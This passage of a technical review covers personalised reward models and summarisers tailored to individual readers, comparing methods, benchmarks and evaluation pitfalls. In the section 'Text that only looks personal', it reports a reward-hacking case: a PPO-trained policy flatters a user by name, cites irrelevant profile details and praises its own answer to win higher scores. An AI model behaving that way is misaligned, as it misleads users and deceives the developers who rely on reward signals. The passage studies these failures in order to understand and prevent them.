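The next experiments used chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. Each simulated user cared about one quality. One dataset had two types of user (helpfulness and honesty), and the other had four, adding instruction-following and truthfulness. The table shows how many choices each reward model predicted correctly, and what share of the components of $z$ varied noticeably between users.

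| Users and language model | Pooled: correct | Variational preference learning: correct | Components that vary | Kim and Kim's remedy: correct | Components that vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| Two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| Four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| Four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

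With four types of user, variational preference learning collapsed at all three settings of the KL penalty that Kim and Kim tried. With two types, the table shows the smaller model's result at its most favourable setting. At a tenth of that penalty, none of the components varied, and at ten times that penalty, 14% did. Lowering the penalty therefore does not reliably prevent collapse.

The problem is different in the rows for two types of user. Most components of $z$ varied between users, but the method was only about 0.1 points more accurate than the pooled model. An encoder can evidently tell readers apart without improving the reward model's predictions. The method's developers had reported a much larger gain, but their test left out the pairs on which the two simulated users agreed.

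### Training a model to pass the test

The remedy, swap-guided preference learning, makes the pattern from the pet experiment part of the training. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance, the encoder has an additional loss of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here $\cos$ is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and $\eta$ weights the second term. The loss is zero when the means of a reader and the invented opposite point in opposite directions and their log-variances match.

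Kim and Kim make two other changes. First, they pass the encoder's output through a series of transformations, which can represent more complicated patterns of taste than a bell curve. These transformations separately handle information that reverses when the choices reverse and information that stays the same. Second, the reward model uses $z$ to rescale and shift its representation of each text.

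The additional loss did little alone. In a test with four types of user and the larger language model, it left accuracy at 57.2%, and none of the components varied. The transformations alone gave 59.1% accuracy, with 11% of the components varying. Using both raised these figures to 62.1% and 94%. The rescaling added almost nothing in this test, but it helped when a quarter of the training choices were wrong. The smaller model then predicted 61.4% of choices correctly with the rescaling and 58.1% without it.

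An encoder trained with this loss will tend to pass the swap test whether or not its output is useful, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence that the remedy works. The gain was about 5 points with four types of user but only 1 point with two types. It also shrank to 1.2 points when the encoder had just two to four of a user's earlier choices to work from, with accuracy of 58.1% compared with 56.9% for the pooled model.

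The invented opposites are not always realistic either. Alice's opposite would prefer battles to civilians, but if Alice always chose the more correct summary, her opposite would always choose the less correct one. Some of the capacity of $z$ may therefore be used for preferences that nearly all readers share.

Kim and Kim tested only reward models, so their results don't show whether a policy would write better text. *VISTA* (2026) has already adopted their idea in a method that infers a person's values from a few survey answers and uses them to steer a language model. It adds a similar loss to prevent collapse, and measures success as the difference between steering with a person's own values and steering with someone else's. This is a more demanding test than comparing vectors, because the difference is zero if the values have no effect on the output.

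In two simulated control tasks, *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) found that this encoder began to output undefined numbers, which stopped the training. The paper calls this posterior collapse too, but it is easier to notice than a reward model whose scores do not depend on the reader, because those scores are still reasonable.

A much simpler profile can fail in the same way. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, one of which put the user's ID before the text as ordinary words. On a dataset with six simulated users whose preferences conflicted on almost every question, this method did not learn their individual tastes, even with more data. The most accurate method on all three datasets used a learned vector for each user, as P-RLHF does. Typing "Alice" above an article may therefore be of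 little use, even if her name appeared throughout the reward model's training data.

### From a reading history to a wish

A reward model may use a reader's profile and still be wrong about what the reader wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that helps to separate this problem from a failure to use the profile. It contains 2,830 questions that people had asked online, each with the person's earlier posts and a list of points they wanted the answer to cover. Google's model Gemini 3 Flash wrote two short answers to each question, one that covered the listed points and one that avoided them.

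In one case, a doctoral student who is bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The list includes communication with the supervisor, which the student often asked about in earlier posts. The preferred answer recommends an open conversation and a proposal for a new direction. The rejected answer recommends changing the research but doesn't mention the supervisor. Both answers are sensible, so a reward model without information about what this student wanted has little basis for scoring the first one higher.

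Without any information about the person, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 72 to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject, which was the best result of any model. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance accuracy to an overlap between what individuals want and what makes an answer good for anybody. Human raters also gave the rejected answers lower marks for helpfulness, between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the preferred ones.

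With the person's history and the actual list of wishes, the same model chose correctly in 98 to 99% of cases. The history alone was much less useful. When Ma and colleagues gave general-purpose reward models the person's ten most relevant earlier posts, the models became less accurate. These models did better when a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely wishes, and were often more accurate than with no profile. The researchers also trained personalised reward models with and without profiles, using five methods on three subjects. Profiles raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons with an eight-billion-parameter language model, but lowered it in 10 of 15 with a three-billion-parameter model.

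This suggests that current models can apply a clearly stated wish far more easily than infer one from a person's past. The 98 to 99% figure is probably too high, because the model that judged the answers had also written them from the same lists. Even so, the gap of more than 20 points is large. A note that Alice wants to know about civilian casualties is likely to be more useful to a reward model than the last ten articles she read.

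### Do better scores lead to better text?

Suppose the reward model does learn Alice's taste. A developer could train a policy against it, but a separate policy for every reader would be expensive. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied a cheaper option called reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model influences each word as the policy writes. The policy proposes its most probable next tokens, and the software picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

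$$\log \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\, r(v\mid x,y_{<t},u)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $u$ is the reader and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward model's influence. The policy's weights stay the same for everyone, and the policy itself never receives the profile.

Rezk and colleagues wanted to know whether reward-model accuracy predicts how well this works. They introduced a measure called policy accuracy, which is the share of a reader's comparisons in which the combined score, summed over all tokens, is higher for the text the reader preferred. A reward model with high accuracy can have low policy accuracy if its scores for single tokens are misleading, or if the policy's own probabilities outweigh them.

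The next table gives their results for TL;DR summaries with a policy of 1.7 billion parameters. All the reward models started from a much smaller language model.

| Reward model | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *LoRe* | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each rater | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.7% |
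| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Pooled, trained to score single tokens | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| None (the policy's own probabilities) | – | 64.6% |

Only *LoRe* improved on the unguided policy. The separate networks were three points more accurate than the pooled reward model but led to a policy accuracy five points lower. Rezk and colleagues measured the rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy accuracy with Kendall's tau, which was between 0.08 and 0.31 for the three sizes of policy they tested. If there are no ties, the two accuracies put 54 to 66% of pairs of methods in the same order, when guessing would give 50%.

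*LoRe* kept nearly all its accuracy in the combined score, so the loss is not inevitable. But this was probably an easy test. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences as a binary matter of style, and 82.6% is far above the roughly 66% that *LoRe* achieved on the raters' real choices. The preferences were probably simulated, like those for long and short summaries in the P-RLHF experiment.

The correlation was also weak on the PRISM conversations, between 0.17 and 0.29. These figures are less certain because the main comparison used only one test choice from each of 139 users. The pooled reward model predicted 77.9% of those choices correctly, but only 64.5% when Rezk and colleagues tested it on all the available choices.

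None of the personalised reward models was more accurate than the pooled one on PRISM, which contradicts the gains of 7 to 10 points that *LoRe* reported. Rezk and colleagues write that the code released for *LoRe* does not reproduce its PRISM results, because of a problem in how it prepares the data. The comparison makes those gains doubtful, but it doesn't settle how well the method can work, because their own version used a small language model and left out the existing reward model that *LoRe* started from.

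### Writing titles for particular researchers

Policy accuracy measures only how a system ranks existing texts. To test the text a model writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model reads a scientific paper's abstract and writes a title, in effect a one-line summary. The reference is the real title, written by the same researcher as the abstract, so it reflects that person's style. The test has about 49 examples from each of 126 researchers, none of whose data was used to train the shared reward models.

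The table shows how many words the generated titles shared with the real ones, measured by ROUGE-1, for policies of four sizes.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| *LoRe* | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Researcher's own examples in the prompt, chosen at random | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
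| Researcher's own examples in the prompt, chosen for similarity | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The pooled reward model and *LoRe* differ by almost 20 points in accuracy, but the titles generated with them scored the same to one decimal place with every policy, probably because neither had much influence on the choice of words. If so, most of the small improvement over the unguided policy might come from always choosing the highest-scoring token.

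The reward models' accuracy in this test also has little to do with personal taste. The rejected title in each pair comes from a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model can often choose correctly by checking which title fits the abstract. This may be why the pooled model did so well. The 20-point lead is therefore weak evidence of which reward model better captures a researcher's style.

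P-RLHF is the only method in this comparison that trains the policy itself to take a learned profile as input. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it ranked existing titles with a policy accuracy of 77.6%, well above the 66.4% with the pooled reward model. But the titles it generated had a ROUGE-1 score of 40.7, about the same as the unguided policy's, so they were not noticeably closer to the titles that researchers wrote.

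Putting a researcher's earlier abstracts and titles in the prompt worked better for larger policies. A seven-billion-parameter policy given similar examples scored about three points higher than with any of the reward models. The smallest policy did slightly worse with examples than without, perhaps because it could not use a longer prompt well. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 also did little better than guessing when predicting a user's choices from three earlier ones. Current models are far larger and better at following examples, so they should benefit more.

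These results don't prove that the larger policies used the personal style in the examples. A model can also learn from eight scientific titles what scientific titles look like in general, and a researcher's papers on one subject often share technical terms. Giving the model a different researcher's titles on the same subject would separate these effects from the effect of personal style.

Rezk and colleagues also show how easily a developer could miss the problem. Some earlier studies of reward-guided decoding used the same reward model to guide the writing and to judge the result. Judged this way, the pooled reward model improved the title in 99.9% of cases. The reward model trained to score single tokens did so in 99.8% of cases with the largest policy, even though the titles it guided had slightly less in common with the real ones than unguided titles did.

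This study used reward-guided decoding on an unchanged policy, so its results do not show what happens when a developer trains a policy by policy gradient. In reward-guided decoding, a reward model that learned from complete texts has to score unfinished ones, and a score for half a title may mean very little. In policy-gradient training, the reward model scores complete texts, and the policy can learn over many attempts which kinds of text score well. However, the version trained to score single tokens had similar problems, so unfinished text may not be the only cause.

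### Can a benchmark predict the results of reinforcement learning?

Ma and colleagues did train policies, and came to a more favourable conclusion about reward-model accuracy. They used each of six existing reward models in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a policy with half a billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In the other, they trained the same policy against the reward model with PPO. A larger language model then judged how well the answers covered the points on each person's list.

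Reward models' accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark predicted the ranking of the resulting policies better than their accuracy on two earlier personalised benchmarks did. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-N selection, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

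The evidence for this is weak because there are only six reward models. A random ranking would have done at least as well as the benchmark about a quarter of the time for PPO and a third of the time for best-of-N. The least accurate reward model, with 54% accuracy, produced the second-best policy in both experiments. Without it, the benchmark would have agreed with PPO on the order of nine of the ten remaining pairs, but there is no good reason to exclude it.

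The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kendall's tau, calculated from Ma and colleagues' results, is 0.33 for PPO and 0.20 for best-of-N, close to the range that Rezk and colleagues found. One team compares its results with a perfect correlation and calls them a crisis, while the other compares its results with earlier benchmarks and calls them an improvement. The correlations in both studies are too low to choose a reward model with confidence.

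The PPO runs also had no KL penalty to keep the policies from exploiting errors in the reward model. The average score was 0.14 before training. It rose to 0.33 with the best reward model but fell below 0.10 with two of the others. One policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society questions, which suggests that its training had become unstable. Some of the differences between policies may therefore reflect how easy each reward model was to exploit, which accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not measure well.

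The experiment shows even less about the use of profiles. The reward models received no information about the person, and Ma and colleagues don't describe giving any to the policy. Yet the policy's score for covering what individual people wanted more than doubled with the best reward model, presumably because better or more thorough answers cover more of what anyone might want. A summariser that learned to mention both the battles and the civilians would score higher on such a measure without remembering anything about Alice.

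*P-GenRM* (2026) comes closer to testing the whole process. It scores a language model's answers by how well they suit a user's earlier choices, and trains the model on these scores with GRPO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average score of several answers to the same question. The model also receives the user's preferences when it writes. Three other language models then rate how personalised its answers are from 1 to 5. Such ratings can show that the answers improved, but measuring how much the improvement depends on the user's preferences would require a comparison with answers based on somebody else's.

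*Customer-R1* (2025) makes such a comparison for a different task. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to predict an online shopper's next action from a description of that shopper. The model predicted 39.6% of actions correctly with the right description and 28.9% when descriptions were shuffled between shoppers. So reinforcement learning can produce a policy that depends on the description it is given. However, the model needed supervised training first. With reinforcement learning alone, it learned to favour simple, frequent actions, which received a good reward with little use of the description.

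### Text that only looks personal

A policy can rely heavily on a reader's profile and still serve that reader badly. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train policies to answer questions from people with detailed profiles. With an ordinary reward model, the policy learned to mention the profile as often as possible.

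In one example, an engineer asks for hotel restaurants with a technological atmosphere and light meals during a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The answer addresses her by name, refers to her Tesla, and compares a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of the servo motors she studies. It ends with a note that the response takes full account of her background and habits. None of this helps her choose a restaurant, but the reward model gave higher scores to answers with such features.

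This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy finds a way to score well without doing what the developer intended. Zhu and colleagues compared the ordinary reward model with one that writes a short critique before it gives marks for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The two were almost equally good at choosing the better of two existing answers, at 78.7% and 80.6%. The policies trained on them were much less alike:

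| Training | Average length | Preferred to GPT-4o's answer, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the ordinary reward model | 995 tokens | 51.8% |
| PPO with the critique-writing reward model | 409 tokens | 59.5% |
| The same, with revised answers added to the training | 447 tokens | 64.1% |

For the last row, the policy rewrote some of its answers in response to the critiques and learned from both versions. A critique can give it more specific information than a single score can, such as that the Tesla is irrelevant.

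The comparison supports the view that a reward model's accuracy on existing texts does not predict the result of training, this time with a policy-gradient method and a policy that receives the profile. The ordinary reward model had few chances to make this mistake when it compared existing answers, but training pushed the policy towards whatever raised the score, including answers that triggered the mistake.

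It is less clear that writing critiques prevented the hacking. Zhu and colleagues had seen certain tricks and instructed the second reward model to deduct points for them: using the person's name, adding notes that praise the answer and listing irrelevant details. The instructions also recommend a length of 300 to 400 tokens and penalise longer answers, so the policy's average of 409 tokens is unsurprising. A policy might still find tricks that the instructions don't mention.

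PPO with the ordinary reward model also helped. In the main comparison, it raised a seven-billion-parameter policy's success rate against GPT-4o from 38.5% after supervised training to 53.1%. The judge was another language model, but it agreed with three human experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

A summary for Alice could go wrong in the same way. It might begin by noting that she cares about civilians and then describe the battles exactly as it would for Bob. Replacing her profile with his would change the opening sentence, so the policy would be superficially responsive. But it would select the same content for both readers, and selecting content is the most important part of summarising.

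### What personalisation can gain and what it can damage

Ignoring the profile makes little difference if readers want nearly the same thing. Dong and colleagues found that the five most active TL;DR raters, whom Park and colleagues had also studied, each agreed with the majority on 81 to 87% of comparisons. These figures are probably somewhat too high as a measure of shared taste, because a rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Still, they leave limited room for a personalised model to improve on a pooled one, and seven of the eight methods performed about equally well on these data. Park and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for personalisation, which is compatible with these results if the advantage was small.

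The choice of method mattered much more when users strongly disagreed, with differences of up to 36% between methods. In another dataset, one of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A model trained only on this user's choices captured their preferences, but the pooled reward model did not. The method with learned vectors, which was the most accurate on average, captured them only in part. Sharing information between users helps when they are similar, but it can pull predictions for an unusual reader towards the majority.

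Learning one person's taste can also damage a reward model's other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on individual users' choices. It got better at predicting those choices, but its performance on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. They call this loss the personalisation tax. The loss appeared in the two datasets with simulated users who disagreed a lot, and hardly at all with the TL;DR raters.

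They measured the damage in reward models and did not train policies on them. If it carried over to a summariser, a reward model that had learned one reader's liking for dramatic summaries might be less likely to penalise invented details. The KL penalty would limit how far the policy could move towards inventing details, but it would also limit how much the policy could adapt to the reader.

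## What have summarisers built for particular readers achieved?

Several research groups have built summarisers that adapt to a particular reader, and the people who tried them usually preferred their summaries to generic ones. It is much less certain that this was because the summaries matched their own taste. Only about half of these systems use reinforcement learning, and the rewards they use are quite different.

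### A policy for one reader and one topic

A developer can store Alice's preferences in a policy's weights by training a policy for her alone, if she gives enough feedback. An early method, structured prediction from partial information (SPPI), applies the policy gradient directly to one person's choices. The policy offers two texts, the person picks one, and SPPI updates the parameters. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, point out that SPPI needs hundreds of thousands of choices in tasks such as translation, even with a simulated user who never makes a mistake. It uses each choice for only one update. It also tends to pair a good text with a poor one, so it is slow to find the best of the good texts.

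APRIL takes about ten news articles on one topic and selects sentences for a 100-word summary. It learns what the reader wants separately from how to produce it. The reader compares pairs of candidate summaries, and a Bradley-Terry model uses the choices to score any summary. Reinforcement learning then searches for a summary with a high score. Because the model can score any number of practice summaries, ten choices are enough to train a policy for thousands of rounds.

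In the version that Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) describe in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, the score of a summary $y$ is

$$\hat U(y)=\tfrac12\,h(y)+\tfrac12\,w\cdot f(y)$$

Here $f(y)$ is a list of 200 numbers based on the word pairs in the summary, and $w$ holds the weights learned from this reader's choices. $h(y)$ is a fixed formula that favours broad coverage and penalises repetition, so the system can score summaries before the reader has made any choices. The reward for a finished summary is its rank by this score among 5,000 randomly assembled summaries.

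The policy learns by temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning that is not a policy gradient method. For every unfinished summary $s$, it estimates a value $V(s)$, the reward that the finished summary will earn. It then picks the next sentence with probability proportional to $e^{V(s')}$, where $s'$ is the draft with that sentence added. Training on 3,000 practice summaries takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary workstation.

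APRIL stores Alice's preferences in $w$ and in the policy, but both are specific to one reader and one set of articles. The system keeps her preferences only from her first comparison to her final summary, and it starts again when she turns to another topic.

### Did readers prefer summaries made from their own choices?

Gao and colleagues had a good reason to want a separate policy for each reader. A summary of the Kennedy assassination should probably mention that Lee Harvey Oswald shot the president if the reader is new to the subject, but a reader who has studied the political background may not need to be told. But their simulated readers all preferred summaries that shared many words with the reference summaries. On one collection of articles, ten choices by a simulated reader raised APRIL's ROUGE-1 score from 0.325 to 0.339, and 100 choices raised it to 0.357, while SPPI's score barely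 moved. Even after 100 choices, the rank correlation between the scores APRIL gave summaries and the simulated reader's true ranking was only about 0.32.

To make the simulation realistic, the team asked 12 people to compare ten pairs of summaries each. When the two summaries' ROUGE scores were far apart, people nearly always chose the higher-scoring one. For one pair with close scores, only seven of the 12 did. The simulation treats the other five choices as random errors that become rarer as the gap widens. But some of those five people may have wanted different content, and a system that learned what they wanted would have done worse in this simulation.

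In the 2018 study, seven people compared APRIL's summaries with SPPI's on three topics, and all of them preferred APRIL's every time. But both systems had learned from a simulated reader, so this tested the summaries' general quality.

The 2019 study was the first to let real readers train the system. Seven people each made ten choices on three topics, then compared the resulting summary with one made from the fixed formula alone. In a second experiment, seven people compared randomly selected APRIL summaries from the first experiment with SPPI summaries that two other people had helped to train. Most of their judgements were therefore of APRIL summaries trained on somebody else's choices.

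| Topic | Preferred APRIL's summary, trained on their own choices, to one without feedback | Preferred APRIL's summary, mostly trained on other people's choices, to SPPI's |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin | 86% | 50% |
| Impeachment of President Clinton | 71% | 82% |
| John Lennon | 57% | 75% |
| Average | 71% | 69% |

In the simulations, SPPI's summaries were about as good after ten choices as after none, so SPPI can roughly stand in for a summariser without feedback. On that reading, readers liked summaries from a system trained on other people's choices almost as much as summaries from one trained on their own. Most of what APRIL learned may therefore have been what nearly everyone wants from these articles. But the numbers are very small. The first column rests on 21 judgements, 15 of which favoured APRIL, and the direction of the result varies by topic.

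The results on the Lennon topic hint slightly at personal taste. The summaries made with feedback had lower average ROUGE scores than those made without it, but four of the seven readers still preferred them.

### Asking about concepts

Comparing whole summaries is tiring, and a reader who does it ten times might as well have read the articles. Ghodratnama, Zakershahrak and Sobhanmanesh (2020), in *Adaptive Summaries*, ask about concepts instead, which can be single words or short phrases. For each concept $c$, the reader accepts or rejects it ($a_c=1$ or $-1$), says how much it matters ($m_c$) and how sure they are ($q_c$). The system chooses the sentences with the largest total of

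$$\sum_{s}\sum_{c\in s} a_c\,q_c\,m_c$$

that fit within the length the reader has set. If Alice accepts "civilian casualties" with importance 3 and rejects "artillery" with importance 1, and is certain of both, a sentence that mentions both contributes 2.

Standard software can solve this optimisation problem, which involves no policy or reinforcement learning. The reader's preferences are a list of weights that she could inspect and correct. If she rejects a whole sentence, the system does not change the weights of the concepts in it, because she may have only found the sentence repetitive. Ghodratnama and colleagues tested the system with simulated readers and measured ROUGE.

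A later system, *SumRecom* (Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak, 2024), adds reinforcement learning. It asks the reader to choose between two concepts at a time, such as "cancer treatment" and "cancer symptoms". Because 100 sentences with four concepts each would produce 79,800 possible pairs, the system starts with very different concepts and gradually moves to similar ones. It learns a ranking of all the concepts from just 10 to 35 answers, then uses the ranking to assemble a pool of candidate summaries. A reward model then learns to score whole summaries as an expert would, and temporal-difference learning trains a policy for the set of documents being summarised.

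In the experiments, a formula replaced the expert: 0.8 times ROUGE-1 plus 0.5 times ROUGE-2 (the overlap in word pairs), minus 0.25 times a measure of repetition. The reader's choices affect which summaries are in the pool, but the reward measures closeness to a reference summary that is the same for everyone. The simulated readers wanted whatever concepts the reference contained, so the reward never conflicted with their preferences. If Alice wanted something the reference left out, the policy would get a lower reward for including it.

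The reported ROUGE-1 scores are weak evidence of whether SumRecom or APRIL learns more from a reader. SumRecom scored 0.341, 0.372 and 0.382 on three collections, compared with 0.325, 0.351 and 0.373 for APRIL. But those APRIL scores are within about 0.001 of the ones Gao and colleagues reported before any feedback. After 100 choices by a simulated reader, APRIL reached 0.357, 0.374 and 0.407. The two studies also cut summaries at different lengths, which makes their scores harder to compare.

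The human test is more encouraging. Ghodratnama and Zakershahrak hired 15 crowd workers, who compared concepts and then chose between the resulting summary and four general ones. They chose their own 83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Comparing concepts took 13 seconds on average, less than half as long as comparing summaries. But the workers had just told the system which concepts they wanted, so this is closer to answering a request than to remembering a preference. The result also depends on how good the four general summaries were.

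### Headlines that readers wrote for themselves

Unlike these studies, the PENS dataset, which Ao, Wang and colleagues released in 2021, records what readers would have written. It does this for news headlines, which are in effect one-line summaries. It contains 113,762 articles from Microsoft News and 500,000 records of which headlines people saw and which they clicked, from about 445,000 users over three weeks in the summer of 2019.

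The test set comes from 103 English-speaking students. According to *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026), each student looked through 1,000 headlines and picked at least 50 articles of interest, which serve as that student's reading history. Each then wrote their preferred headline for each of 200 articles they had not seen. The assignments overlapped, so each article has about four headlines by different students. Editors removed headlines with factual errors. Researchers can therefore compare a headline generated for one student with the headline that student wrote and with those other students wrote for the same article.

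The users in the training set clicked on articles but wrote no headlines, so a generator has no examples of the right headline for each person. *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation* (2025) instead treats the original headline of an article that a user clicked as if it were that user's preferred headline. A headline that thousands of people clicked is weak evidence of what any one of them prefers, so the method limits how many users each article can represent. It also excludes these articles from the generator's earlier training, because a generator already trained on them did not learn to vary its headlines by reader.

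Reinforcement learning is another solution, because it needs a reward but no correct answer. In the framework that Ao and colleagues published with the data, an encoder borrowed from news recommendation turns the articles a reader clicked into one vector. The generator is a pointer network, which at each step either writes a word from its vocabulary or copies one from the article. Ao and colleagues tried three ways of using the reader's vector in the generator: to set its starting state, to influence which words of the article receive attention, or to influence the choice between writing and copying.

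A policy-gradient stage then rewards headlines that closely match the reader's vector, are fluent as measured by a language model, and overlap with the article's text. No person rates the headlines, so everything the policy learns about Alice comes from her clicks. The encoder that produces her vector also sets the standard for judging the match, so if it wrongly represents her interest in civilians as an interest in battles, the policy receives a higher reward for writing about battles.

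*Panoramic Interests* (2025) reports ROUGE-1 scores, measured against the students' headlines, of 26.2 and 28.0 for the PENS framework with two different encoders, and 32.3 for a later system. It notes that no measure of personalisation is widely accepted, and instead uses language models to compare headlines based on a user's clicks.

*Improved Personalized Headline Generation via Denoising Fake Interests from Implicit Feedback* (2025) introduces a test set with more readers (1,000) but fewer headlines (9,823). It also records how long people spent on each article, which helps distinguish real interest from a stray click. But language models wrote the headlines, and annotators picked the one that seemed to fit each reader's history. The 103 students' headlines are still better evidence of what readers want, because the students wrote them for themselves.

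### A persona and an AI judge

Of these summarisers, SUMFORU (Feng and Jiang, 2025) is trained most like current language models. It summarises product reviews for a particular customer. It receives 15 to 50 reviews and a persona, which is a short description of the customer that includes their preferences. It then writes a summary and scores how well the product suits the customer from 1 to 10. For training, a language model wrote the personas from the past reviews of real Amazon customers, some of whom had written only three. In use, customers would describe themselves.

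The policy has four billion parameters and was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate summaries by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that was also given the customer's later review of the product. The policy then wrote several summaries for each case, and Qwen3-235B compared them in pairs for how well they matched the persona. PPO trained the policy on the resulting rewards. The training set had 3,000 cases from ten product categories.

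Qwen3-235B was also one of the two judges in the evaluation. The table shows each judge's scores, from 0 to 1, for how well the summaries fit the personas. It also shows how closely the suitability scores matched the true ones, which presumably come from the customers' own ratings.

| Policy | Fit to persona, judged by Qwen3-235B | Fit to persona, judged by gpt-oss-120b | Rank correlation with true suitability |
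|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Original model with improved instructions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| After imitation | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| After PPO | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

PPO raised the fit to the personas by 0.34 when scored by the model that had supplied the rewards, but by only 0.17, still a sizeable gain, when scored by the other model. The final policy also fitted the personas better than the original model did on three product categories outside the training set, but that comparison does not separate the effects of PPO and imitation. Feng and Jiang acknowledge that using language models both to train and to judge is circular.

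Only the last column depends on what customers actually thought. Almost all the improvement there came from imitation, and PPO added less than 0.01. That doesn't mean PPO failed, because it did not directly reward accurate suitability scores. But the evidence for its benefit comes from judges who read a description of the customer, not from customers themselves. This includes the human test, in which three annotators ranked summaries for ten cases. They agreed well with one another and put the PPO version first 80% of the time.

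A summary could also score well by repeating the persona, as the policy did with the Tesla owner in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. After PPO, SUMFORU's summaries were slightly more similar to the personas in wording and meaning. This could be because the policy chose product details better or because it repeated more of the persona. To help tell which, researchers could give the policy another customer's persona and check which product details change.

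### A rating after every summary

A persona stays fixed until somebody rewrites it, but PREFER, by Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), which also summarises product reviews, learns from a single rating between 0 and 1 after each summary. It keeps what it has learned when the customer moves on to another product, which APRIL could not do when its reader changed topic.

The system first sorts over a million review sentences into ten aspects, which are recurring themes such as fragrance or packaging. Its memory of a customer is a list of ten weights that add up to one. For each product it selects sentences on the aspects with high weights, avoiding repetition, and an ordinary language model rewrites them as a summary. After the customer's rating $f$, each weight changes by the rule

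$$\hat w_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\hat w_k\,\exp\big(\eta\,(f-b)\,z_k\big)}{\sum_j \hat w_j\,\exp\big(\eta\,(f-b)\,z_j\big)}$$

where $z_k$ is the share of the selected sentences devoted to aspect $k$, $b$ is an average of the customer's earlier ratings, and $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose there were only two aspects, fragrance and packaging, each weighted 0.5, and 80% of the summary was about fragrance. With a step size of 1, a rating 0.3 above the customer's average would raise the weight on fragrance to 0.54, and a rating 0.3 below it would lower the weight to 0.46.

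PREFER's update rule resembles the policy gradient because it reinforces whatever did better than a baseline. But the rule changes only the estimate of the customer's interests, so PREFER learns which evidence to pass to the language model without training the model itself.

The ratings in the learning experiments were simulated. When the simulated customer's taste was a list of weights on the same ten aspects, a measure of how well the chosen sentences served that taste was 0.40 in the last 20 rounds with learning and 0.10 without it. Roy and colleagues also simulated a customer whose interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. A version that always chose the highest-scoring sentences adapted poorly, probably because it rarely showed the new aspect and so got no ratings for it. Adding some randomness to the choice helped.

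The gains were much smaller when the ratings came from other sources. When they were based on a taste estimated from a separate part of a real customer's reviews, learning raised the average rating by 0.0016, though the system's first guess was already close, leaving little to learn. When a language model simulated the customer, the gain was 0.022 (plausible range 0.002 to 0.049). In another comparison, Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing new options against familiar ones, had an average rating of 0.696, almost the same as PREFER's 0.701.

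In a separate study, 61 people read a description of a viewing situation and compared two summaries of reviews of the same film or show, one written for that situation and one generic. They found the summary written for the situation more useful in 69.9% of 259 comparisons. This supports selecting evidence by aspect. The study did not test whether the system can learn a person's interests from ratings, because it gave participants a situation and the system did not learn from their answers.

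### Keeping more of a reading history

Click histories are easier to collect than ratings, but compressing one into a single vector, as the PENS framework does, may lose much of its information. One research group has worked on this problem in two recent projects, PerAugy and REPAIR. None of the improvements described below comes from reinforcement learning.

PerAugy changes the data an encoder learns from. Chatterjee, Sonawane and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers*, observed that the PENS histories contain few changes of topic. They made more varied histories by exchanging segments between different people's. To smooth the transitions, they replaced some headlines in the borrowed segments with text from the same article that fitted better with what came before. Encoders trained on these artificial histories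 predicted readers' interests more accurately. Two existing headline generators that used these encoders improved by an average of 61% on a version of PerSEval, Dasgupta and colleagues' measure of personalisation.

The artificial histories also include headlines that the 103 students wrote for the PENS test set, so the gains are hard to compare with those of systems that learned from clicks alone.

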